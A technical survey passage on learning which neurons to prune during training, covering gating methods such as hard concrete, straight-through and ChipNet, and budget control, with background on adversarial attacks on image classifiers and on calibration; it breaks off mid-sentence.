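# Learning which neurons to prune during training, and what pruning does to robustness and calibration

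## Neurons, masks and attacks: the background

Pruning a neural network means removing parts of it to make it smaller or faster, ideally with little loss of accuracy. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, while unstructured pruning removes single connections. One family of methods selects neurons during training by giving each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Training adjusts the gates along with the weights and drives some of the gates to 0. Engineers can then remove the neurons whose gates are 0. The pruned network needs less computing power to run on a phone or a traffic camera, but it may react differently when someone tampers with its input, and its confidence may no longer match its accuracy. Published findings conflict on both points.

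### What disappears with a neuron

In a fully connected layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The layer's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron. Each neuron's output goes to every neuron in the next layer, and the weights on that output form one column of the next layer's matrix. Removing neuron $k$ of layer $l$ therefore deletes row $k$ of layer $l$'s matrix and column $k$ of the next, which *DepGraph* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) writes as $w_l[k,:]$ and $w_{l+1}[:,k]$.

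A small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, makes the count easy. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28 × 28 image), hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. Leaving out the added constants, the weights come to:

| Matrix | Full network | Both hidden layers halved |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 784 × 300 = 235,200 | 784 × 150 = 117,600 |
| First to second hidden layer | 300 × 100 = 30,000 | 150 × 50 = 7,500 |
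| Second hidden layer to output | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| Total | 266,200 | 125,600 |

With half the hidden neurons gone, 47% of the weights remain. The middle matrix shrinks to a quarter of its size because it loses both rows and columns, while the other two shrink along one side only. Removing a neuron from the first hidden layer removes 784 + 100 = 884 weights, but removing one from the second removes only 310. This difference matters for methods that learn a mask, the full set of a network's gates. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, trained this same network with gates on the input pixels as well. They ended with 219 pixels, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, at 1.4% test error. *L0-ARM* (2019), a follow-up method, counts that as 73.98% of the weights pruned. All the hidden neurons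 removed were in the first layer, where each gate controls more weights than in the second.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, whose input is a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels (a colour photograph has three). A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 for each input channel, that slides across the stack and produces one new channel. It is the counterpart of a neuron, and "neuron" can refer to either. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) explains that removing a filter also removes the channel it produced and the slice of every filter in the next layer that works on that channel. If a layer has 64 input channels and the next layer has 128 filters, all 3 × 3, then removing one filter from the first layer deletes 64 × 9 = 576 weights there and 128 × 9 = 1,152 in the next layer.

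Convolutional weights are applied at every position of the grid, so the saving in arithmetic can differ a lot from the saving in parameters. Li and colleagues pruned VGG-16, a plain stack of mostly convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They removed 64% of the parameters but only 34% of the arithmetic. Error was 6.75% before pruning and 6.60% after retraining, though they reported the best result seen during retraining, which slightly favours the pruned network. Anyone who sets a budget, a limit on what may remain, therefore has to say whether it counts neurons, parameters or operations.

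Some neurons can only be pruned together with others. In a residual network, a block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$, which the network adds to the block's input $x$ to give $x + F(x)$. The addition is done channel by channel, so $x$ and $F(x)$ need the same channels in the same order. Removing channel 7 from only the block's last layer breaks the sum, so channel 7 must also be removed from the shortcut and from every other block that adds to the same stream. For blocks with a convolution on the shortcut, Li and colleagues ranked the shortcut's filters to choose which to prune, then removed the same indices from the block's second layer. Any filter in the block's first layer can be removed, because that layer's channels aren't part of the sum. Fang and colleagues automated the grouping with a graph of the dependencies between layers, and *PruneNAS* (2026) builds on this kind of grouping,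 with a separate pruning level for each group.

The constraint is expensive. Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin (2018), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization*, let the mask close almost any channel and wrote a special residual block that copes with mismatched channels. When they put ordinary residual blocks back, which have to compute many of the masked channels anyway, the reduction they really got on CIFAR-10 shrank by 12% where the target was half the original size and by 58% where it was a sixteenth. (Size here means the total volume of the channels, not the number of weights.)

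### Zeros that stay in place

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they seem least useful. If half of the 266,200 weights above are zeroed, scattered across the three matrices, the matrices remain 784 × 300, 300 × 100 and 100 × 10, and an ordinary matrix multiplication still computes all 266,200 products. To gain speed, the software has to store the positions of the surviving weights and skip the rest, which can take more time than it saves. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models with about half their weights zeroed, where the record of positions can take up as much space as the weights themselves. Its GPU routine, from July 2026, is the first to beat plain dense multiplication at that level, partly because it packs most of the surviving weights into the only sparse pattern that the fast units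 of modern GPUs support, two nonzero values in every group of four.

Structured pruning avoids the problem because the remaining matrices are smaller but still dense, so standard hardware can run them without special support, according to *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026). But it must keep or remove whole neurons, and methods that can choose individual weights usually keep more accuracy, according to Zhong, You and colleagues (2023) in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*.

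Like setting scattered weights to zero, closing a neuron's gate doesn't by itself save computation, because the layer still computes the neuron's output and then multiplies it by 0. The saving comes only when engineers rebuild the layer without that neuron.

### Before, during or after training

Pruning is a search for a mask, and Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, state the problem like this:

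$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that multiplies them entry by entry, and the loss $L$ measures the network's error on training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in $m$, and $k$ is the budget. In structured pruning, all the weights of a neuron share an entry, so the example network needs 400 entries for its hidden layers instead of 266,200. That is still too many to set by trial and error, because there are about $10^{118}$ ways to keep 150 of the 300 neurons in the first hidden layer and 50 of the 100 in the second. The network's density is the share of entries equal to one, and its sparsity is one minus its density.

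Pruning methods differ in when they look for the mask. Pruning before training finds a small subnetwork first and trains only that. Pruning after training, the classic approach, trains the full network, prunes it, and then fine-tunes it by training the remaining weights further. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* recommends repeating this cycle several times and pruning a little each time. Pruning during training changes the mask and the weights together.

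A reasonable objection to choosing neurons during training is that the weights are still changing, so a method may discard some that would have become important later. *SPRUNN* (2026) makes this argument and prunes only after training has converged. *ONNXPruner* (2024) adds that pruning during training makes training longer and requires changes to the procedure. The first objection matters less if cuts can be reversed. A gate that has shrunk can grow again if the neuron turns out to be useful, and *SPRUNN* cites a method that keeps updating pruned weights so that they can recover. The boundary between "during" and "after" is also blurry. Lemaire and colleagues, for example, trained weights and gates together, cut the network once, and then fine-tuned what was left.

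### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a more exact definition. If the network classifies an input $x$ correctly, then an input $z$ is adversarial if it is a valid image, the network puts it in a different class, and its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The most common distance, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. On MNIST it is often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a visible change.

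The simplest attack needs one gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to reduce the error. The attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage as the sum of many tiny changes. If a neuron has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $a$, the attack can shift its sum by $\varepsilon a n$, which is large when the image has many pixels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), FGSM reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily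 trained MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes. If a step leaves that set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the limit.

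Mądry and colleagues also built the standard defence, adversarial training, out of this attack. It is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst allowed change $\delta$ to an input, which PGD approximates; the outer minimum is ordinary weight training on the altered inputs. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to be rerun at every training step. With seven PGD steps, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, one update takes roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. The resulting network had a clean accuracy (on unmodified test images) of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, was 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for PGD with seven steps and 45.8% for PGD with twenty. Robust accuracy thus varied by about ten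 points for the same network and the same $\varepsilon$, so a reported value means little unless the attack is also specified.

PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD on the usual loss, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. The model's raw outputs were so large that the gradient vanished almost everywhere, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the outputs by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions. Pruning may well change the scale of the outputs too, so a pruned network that seems to withstand PGD should be checked further.

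Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one of them with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than ten points in 13 cases. They proposed it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. It is still the usual benchmark, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable one.

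By that measure, the most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and 93.6% clean accuracy. But *VanillaBench* also reports that the robust CIFAR-10 models at this limit have, on average, 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture.

Adversarial training also seems to need large networks, which complicates pruning. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training of the same networks worked. Still, a network that starts large and then shrinks may differ from one that was small all along. A ResNet-56 (a residual network) that Li and colleagues pruned and retrained on CIFAR-10 had 6.94% error on clean images, while the same pruned architecture trained from scratch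 had 8.69%. Robust accuracy may not follow the same pattern.

A network can also be very confident when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one MNIST network with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated network, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

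Pruned networks often run on small devices with little central oversight. Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker is more likely to get hold of the whole model there. We therefore need to know how a network can learn which neurons to drop while it trains, and how dropping them affects its reliability, both under attack and in the confidence it reports.

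## How a network learns which neurons to keep

Each neuron can be kept or pruned, so a network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible masks, far too many to try one by one. Gradient descent finds good weights without such a search, but it can't learn a mask directly. Suppose the gate $m_k$ of neuron $k$ is 1 when a trainable score $a_k$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. A small change in the score almost never flips the gate, so it almost never changes the loss. The gradient with respect to the score is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

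Making the gate random helps. Let it be open with probability $\pi_k = \sigma(a_k)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The average loss over many random masks then changes smoothly with the score. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derived its gradient:

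$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial a_k} = \pi_k(1-\pi_k)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(m_k=1) - L(m_k=0)\big]$$

They also proved that the quantity $(m_k - \pi_k)\,L$ equals this gradient on average. This estimator is a special case of the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE and needs only the random mask and the resulting loss, but its estimates vary widely. If the gate is open half the time, and the loss is 2.0 with the neuron and 2.1 without it, the true gradient is $0.25 \times (-0.1) = -0.025$. A single estimate is either $+1.0$ or $-1.05$, about forty times too large and with the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 2.05 from the loss makes both estimates exactly $-0.025$. In a real network, though, hundreds of other gates also change the loss at the same step, and a baseline can't cancel their effect. When Bengio and colleagues trained gates this way on MNIST, they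 needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates than for the rest of the network.

Most methods therefore use gates that work with backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients layer by layer.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced the best-known gate of this kind in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. It can take any value between 0 and 1, but it is also exactly 0 or exactly 1 a good part of the time. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. The other settings are constants: a temperature $\beta = 2/3$ and two limits, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. Each training step computes a fresh value for the gate:

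1. Noise: draw $u$ evenly from between 0 and 1, and compute $\log u - \log(1-u)$.
2. Sigmoid: $s = \sigma\big((\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha)/\beta\big)$, which lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch: $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$, which lies between $-0.1$ and $1.1$.
4. Clamp: $z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$, which turns everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1.

With $\log\alpha = 0$, four draws might look like this:

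| $u$ | After the sigmoid | After the stretch | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

The older "concrete" gate stops after the sigmoid and omits the stretch, so it never reaches 0 and every neuron keeps contributing a little.

All the randomness is in $u$, which doesn't depend on $\log\alpha$. For a given $u$, the gate is a deterministic function of $\log\alpha$, so backpropagation can differentiate it. When the clamp takes effect, the gradient for that draw is zero, but the next draw may put the gate between 0 and 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

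The chance that a gate is open has a closed formula, which Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization*, derive step by step. The gate is shut when $\bar{s} \le 0$, which means $s \le 1/12$ with these limits. The noise term follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is the sigmoid itself, so

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) = \sigma(\log\alpha + 1.60).$$

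At $\log\alpha = 0$, the probability that a neuron's gate is nonzero is about 0.83, so a layer of 300 such neurons keeps about 250 on average at any step. About 17% of draws give exactly 0, another 17% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. The expected number of neurons kept changes smoothly with every $\log\alpha$, so training can penalize or constrain it using ordinary gradients.

To remove whole neurons, all the weights of a neuron share a gate. In the MNIST network that Louizos and his co-authors pruned, each gate multiplies all the outgoing weights of its pixel or neuron: 300 weights for a pixel, 100 for a neuron in the first hidden layer and 10 for one in the second. In a convolutional layer, one gate multiplies a whole channel at every position. The penalty weights each gate's chance of being open by the number of weights behind it:

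$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta\|_0 = \sum_{g} |g|\; P(z_g \neq 0)$$

At $\log\alpha = 0$, a neuron in the first hidden layer counts as 83 expected weights, but one in the second counts as only 8.3, which explains why all 100 neurons in the second layer survived.

After training, the random gate has to become a fixed one. The obvious choice is its median, the value at $u = 0.5$:

$$\hat{z} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha/\beta) - 0.1)\big)$$

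*L0onie* (Ramirez and Gallego-Posada, 2022) uses the gate's median, which reaches 0 at $\log\alpha \approx -1.60$, where the chance of the gate being open falls to one half. The original paper's formula leaves out $\beta$ and reaches 0 only at about $-2.40$, where the gate is still open in 31% of draws. For example, a gate with $\log\alpha = -2$ is open 40% of the time in training. The median removes its neuron, while the original formula keeps the neuron at 4% of its normal output. The two formulas can therefore give different neuron counts, so it helps to check which one each implementation uses before comparing their results.

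### The straight-through estimator

A simpler option is to keep the gate strictly binary and replace its useless derivative with 1. This is the straight-through estimator, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in a 2012 lecture. With learning rate $\eta$, the score's update is

$$a_k \leftarrow a_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k}.$$

If the gate multiplies the neuron's output $h_k$, the derivative on the right is $h_k$ times the gradient with respect to the gated output. This derivative can be nonzero even when the gate is closed, as long as the layer still computes $h_k$, so a closed gate can open again.

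*Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) interprets this update as an estimate of the exact gradient, which depends on the difference between the loss with the neuron and the loss without it. A training step measures only one of these losses, and the straight-through estimator approximates the other by extrapolating linearly from the current gate value. This approximation can favor removing a useful neuron. Suppose the loss depends on the gate as $L(m) = 2.1 - 0.3m + 0.2m^2$. Keeping the neuron reduces the loss from 2.1 to 2.0. But the slope at $m = 1$ is $+0.1$, so the update lowers the score of an open gate. The slope at $m = 0$ is $-0.3$, so the update raises the score of a closed gate, and the gate may go back and forth indefinitely.

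Bengio and colleagues note that the straight-through estimator is biased. Its sign is correct with a single layer of gates, but this isn't guaranteed when the gradient passes through more layers. In their experiment, a small network selected about a tenth of 2,000 hidden neurons to compute for each MNIST image. The straight-through estimator still did best, with a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased estimator.

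*Reservoir of Importance* (2026) reports the opposite result for learning which two of every four weights to keep in a language model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a straight-through variant reached a perplexity of 30.58, against 21.27 for soft gates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Neither experiment permanently removes neurons, so they don't settle which estimator is better for that.

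Several methods apply the estimator to whole filters. *Cascaded channel pruning using hierarchical self-distillation* (2020) trains one score per filter, sets a single threshold across all convolutional layers, and sums the gradient over everything the filter's gate affects. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) keeps updating the weights of masked channels so that they can return. *Learning a Consensus Sub-Network with Polarization Regularization and One Pass Training* (2023) passes the gradient only while the gate's input is between −1 and 1, to stop a large gradient from fixing a gate at 0 or 1 permanently. But an input that jumps past 1 in a single step then gets no gradient through the gate, so only something else can bring it back.

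### Bayesian dropout masks

Dropout is an old technique against overfitting that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, usually with the same probability for every neuron in a layer. Bayesian versions learn a separate noise level for each neuron. A common form multiplies the neuron's output by

$$\theta_k = 1 + \sigma_k\,\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

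and trains the noise level $\sigma_k$ (a number here, not the sigmoid) along with the weights, using the loss

$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta_k)\,\|\,p(\theta_k)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the learned distribution $q$ is from a prior $p$ chosen to favour heavy noise. Each update moves $\sigma_k$ down the gradient of both terms. If the network's predictions depend on the neuron, noise in its output raises the error, so $\sigma_k$ stays small. Otherwise, the prior pushes $\sigma_k$ up until the output is almost pure noise. After training, researchers remove the neurons whose noise level is above a threshold.

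The mask therefore never contains an exact zero during training. As *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* points out, these methods train the full network throughout, and someone has to choose the threshold. The prior also treats a neuron with 10 outgoing weights just like one with 300. That isn't always a disadvantage, as the paper's comparison on the MNIST network shows. (The weight counts below follow from the layer sizes.)

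| Method | Pixels, first layer, second layer | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse variational dropout | 512, 114, 72 | 67,296 (25%) | 1.8% |
| Bayesian compression, normal-Jeffreys prior | 278, 98, 13 | 28,648 (11%) | 1.8% |
| Bayesian compression, horseshoe prior | 311, 86, 14 | 28,090 (11%) | 1.8% |
| Hard concrete, one penalty strength | 219, 214, 100 | 69,266 (26%) | 1.4% |
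| Hard concrete, separate strength per layer | 266, 88, 33 | 26,642 (10%) | 1.8% |

When all layers share one penalty strength, the hard concrete network is more accurate than the two Bayesian compression networks but keeps more than twice as many weights. When each layer has its own strength, it is about as small as they are and has the same error. So in this comparison, the choice of gate matters less than setting the penalty strength for each layer.

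The two approaches are also closely related. A "spike-and-slab" prior makes each weight exactly 0 with some probability and otherwise draws it from a bell curve. With this prior and a few simplifying assumptions, the Bayesian loss is the sum of the training error, a fixed penalty for each open gate and a KL term for the gates. Dropping the KL term, which can't be negative, gives the hard concrete method's objective. The fixed penalty is then the amount of information about the training data that a weight with an open gate can hold.

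### ChipNet's approximate step function

ChipNet needs no randomness. Tiwari, Bamba and colleagues (2021), in *ChipNet*, start from a trained network and give each channel a score $\psi$, which passes through two functions:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\psi}}, \qquad z = 1 - e^{-\gamma\tilde{z}} + \tilde{z}\,e^{-\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control steepness and are unrelated to the constants of the hard concrete gate. The second function approximates a step. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and raises every value in between, by more as $\gamma$ grows. Tiwari and colleagues start $\gamma$ at 2 and double it every two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and they raise $\beta$ slowly from 1. An intermediate value $\tilde{z} = 0.2$ becomes a gate of 0.36 at first and 0.96 six epochs later.

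The training loss includes a "crispness" term, $\sum_k(\tilde{z}_k - z_k)^2$, which is zero only when every gate is exactly 0 or 1. The full update is

$$\psi_k \leftarrow \psi_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\psi_k}\big(L + 10\,L_{\text{crisp}} + 30\,L_{\text{budget}}\big),$$

where the last term penalises any departure from the budget. Both functions are needed. When Tiwari and colleagues used only the first, the gates bunched together around a single value. The budget was satisfied, but there was no clear ranking of the channels.

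The formulas also have a weakness. The gap between $\tilde{z}$ and $z$ is widest at $\tilde{z} \approx 0.42$ when $\gamma = 2$, but at 0.17 when $\gamma = 16$. The crispness term pushes gates shut below that point and open above it, so as $\gamma$ grows it would open more and more gates, and only the budget term prevents this. The training error also loses influence as $\gamma$ grows. At $\gamma = 16$ and $\tilde{z} = 0.5$, the slope of the second function is only 0.005, so hardly any of the error's gradient reaches the score. Much of the selection therefore probably happens in the first few epochs.

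A 164-layer residual network pruned to 10% of its channels reached 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% before pruning. Network slimming, which ranks channels by a learned scaling factor, reached 87.1%.

### From a soft mask to a binary one

Tiwari and colleagues measured those accuracies after fine-tuning, and accuracy before it was much lower. They cut a wide residual network to a sixteenth of its channel volume on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With the binary mask in place but before fine-tuning, the best validation accuracy across many settings was 5.5%. After fine-tuning, test accuracy was about 72%.

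The collapse comes from the difference between the soft mask used in training and the binary mask used afterwards. If a layer has 300 gates, all at 0.5, their sum is 150. This meets a budget of half the neurons, but the layer still uses all 300 at half strength. Rounding the gates either keeps every neuron or removes every neuron. Ranking the gates and keeping the top 150 meets the budget, but the choice then depends on tiny differences between them.

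Only part of this gap is unavoidable. To save computation, a removed neuron's gate must be exactly 0, but a surviving neuron's gate doesn't have to be 1. If the gate is 0.6, multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by 0.6 and then deleting the gate leaves the network's output unchanged. The hard concrete method does this with its final gates, but ChipNet rounds the surviving gates up to 1, which changes those neurons' outputs too.

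A common way to narrow the gap is to penalise gate values between 0 and 1. *Training Sparse Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Subramanya and Babu, 2016) adds a penalty of $g(1-g)$ to the loss for each gate value $g$. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and it equals the variance of a random gate that is open with probability $g$. The method gates individual weights, using a threshold of 0.5 and the straight-through estimator. It cut a small convolutional network for MNIST from 431,000 weights to 18,000, and accuracy fell from 99.20% to 99.19%.

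Other methods sharpen the gates gradually. *SPAR* (2026), a method for shrinking models that control robots, starts its scores at $+1.5$ for the channels it initially selects to keep and $-1.5$ for the others, then multiplies them inside the sigmoid by a factor that rises to 10. A score of 1.5 gives a gate of 0.82 at a factor of 1, but 0.9999997 at a factor of 10. The gates should therefore be close to 0 or 1 by the time the method cuts at zero and physically removes the closed channels, but it still fine-tunes the smaller model afterward. *SparseForge* (2026), which prunes groups of weights in language models, treats an abrupt switch to a binary mask as harmful. It blends the soft mask into its binary version over many steps, then freezes the mask and fine-tunes briefly.

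The network can also train with a soft mask and its rounded version at once. In *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), the loss includes the difference between the network's predictions with the two masks. Rounding blocks the gradient, so this term needs the straight-through estimator.

The noise in hard concrete gates also creates a mismatch, because the network trains under thousands of random masks and then runs under a single fixed one. Ramirez and Gallego-Posada got worse results when they trained on sampled gates, so they trained on the median gates instead. Their networks are unusual in that each one memorises a single image and the gates act on individual weights. Training on median gates removes the mismatch, but once a median gate is shut, the training error has no gradient with respect to it. The gradient from their size constraint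 remains, but it can only lower $\log\alpha$ further, so the gate stays shut. With noise, a gate at $\log\alpha = -3$ is still open in about a fifth of the training steps, which gives a useful neuron some chance of coming back.

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the noise lowers accuracy. The researchers froze the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model, and trained only the gates, removing 20% of its attention heads (units that combine information from different words) and neurons. With ordinary hard concrete gates, the model's average accuracy on a set of benchmarks fell from 65.96% before pruning to 59.95%. Removing the noise and adding a penalty on intermediate values raised it to 61.74%. Replacing the bounded gate with $m = \max(0, z)$, which can exceed 1, and using a separate score between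 0 and 1 to count the remaining heads and neurons raised it further, to 63.92%. On a second model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, the first change added only 0.07 points and the second 0.15.

The noise seems to hurt results on LLaMA-7B, but the first step both removed the noise and changed the penalty, so their effects can't be separated. Frozen weights may make the problem worse than usual because they can't adapt to a fluctuating mask. In both models, letting the surviving neurons change in strength helped more than removing the noise.

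### Testing neurons by removing them

All the methods so far estimate a neuron's value from gradients. Another approach is to switch a neuron off and measure how the loss changes. Doing this for every neuron on the full dataset is slow, so *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) spreads a limited number of trials over the neurons. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, balancing trying new ones against returning to the best so far. Here each neuron is a machine, and a high payout means that the neuron is safe to remove.

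The method starts from a trained network and works on one layer. In each trial it picks a neuron $i$, measures the loss on a small batch of data with and without that neuron, and switches the neuron back on. The difference $\Delta_i = L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}$ is positive if the network did better without it. The reward is

$$r_i = \min\left\{1, \max\left\{0, \frac{\tau + \Delta_i}{c}\right\}\right\},$$

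where $\tau$ is a tolerance for small increases in loss and $c$ sets the scale. If $\tau = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, a removal that raises the loss by 0.02 earns a reward of 0.3. After $T$ trials, the method permanently deletes the $q$ neurons with the highest average rewards. Ameen and Vadera call $T$ the "play budget". It limits the number of trials and doesn't affect how many neurons survive, which depends only on $q$.

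They compared several rules for picking the next neuron. UCB1 picks the one with the highest value of

$$\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the neuron's average reward, $n_i$ the number of times the method has tested it and $t$ the current trial. The second term favours neurons with few tests. Thompson sampling counts each trial as a success or a failure, keeps a probability distribution over each neuron's success rate, draws a random value from each distribution and tests the neuron with the highest one.

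Ameen and Vadera ran the method on 14 combinations of network, layer and dataset, without fine-tuning, and compared it with two cheaper rules: removing the neurons with the smallest weights, and a greedy rule based on how much each neuron's output varies. Some of the accuracies:

| Network and data | Neurons removed from the layer | Unpruned | UCB1 | Smallest weights | Output variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
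| LeNet, MNIST | 62% of 128 | 98% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 50% of 4,096 | 56% | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 21% of 512 | 81% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 20% of 512 | 43% | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| Bidirectional LSTM, IMDB reviews | 78% of 64 | 82% | 84% | 80% | 81% |

Across 14 tests of 11 methods, where a higher rank is better, UCB1 had a mean rank of 8.68, Thompson sampling 8.14, the unpruned networks 3.32, the greedy rule 2.03 and the smallest-weights rule 1.75. Ranks had to differ by at least 3.22 to be statistically significant, so UCB1 did significantly better than the unpruned networks and both simple rules. It did not do significantly better than any other bandit rule, the lowest of which had a mean rank of 6.04. On 16 tabular classification datasets, UCB1 pruning and the unpruned network also did not differ significantly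 (19.06 and 18.53, with a required difference of 8.07).

The way UCB1 allocates trials may not be what helps. Ameen and Vadera set the play budget to at least twice the number of neurons in the layer. At exactly twice, in a layer of 512, UCB1 tests every neuron exactly twice, whatever the rewards. This is because once $t$ passes about 340, the bonus for a neuron tested once exceeds the bonus for one tested twice by more than 1, and average rewards can't differ by more than 1. At that budget, UCB1's advantage over the simple rules can only come from measuring the loss directly.

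The method's main weakness is that it tests neurons one at a time. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone does no harm, so both get high rewards and may both be pruned. Hard concrete gates are less prone to this because, at $\log\alpha = 0$, about 50 of 300 neurons are off at any training step, and the loss reflects the effect of removing them together. However, Ameen and Vadera didn't compare their method with learned gates. Their comparison with simple rules also left out fine-tuning, which puts those rules at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues, for example, retrained the network after pruning filters by the size of their weights.

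## How the number of surviving neurons is controlled

Most neurons lower the training loss at least slightly, so training on the loss alone would leave nearly all the gates open. A pruning method therefore needs a way to close gates, and it should stop closing them once the network is the size the user wants. Some methods add a fixed penalty for each open gate and accept whatever size results. Others set a target size and adjust the penalty during training to reach it.

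### A price or a limit

Louizos, Welling and Kingma used a price. With their hard concrete gates, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta\odot z)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\phi$ for the trainable numbers behind the gates $z$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed coefficient. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the price with a limit:

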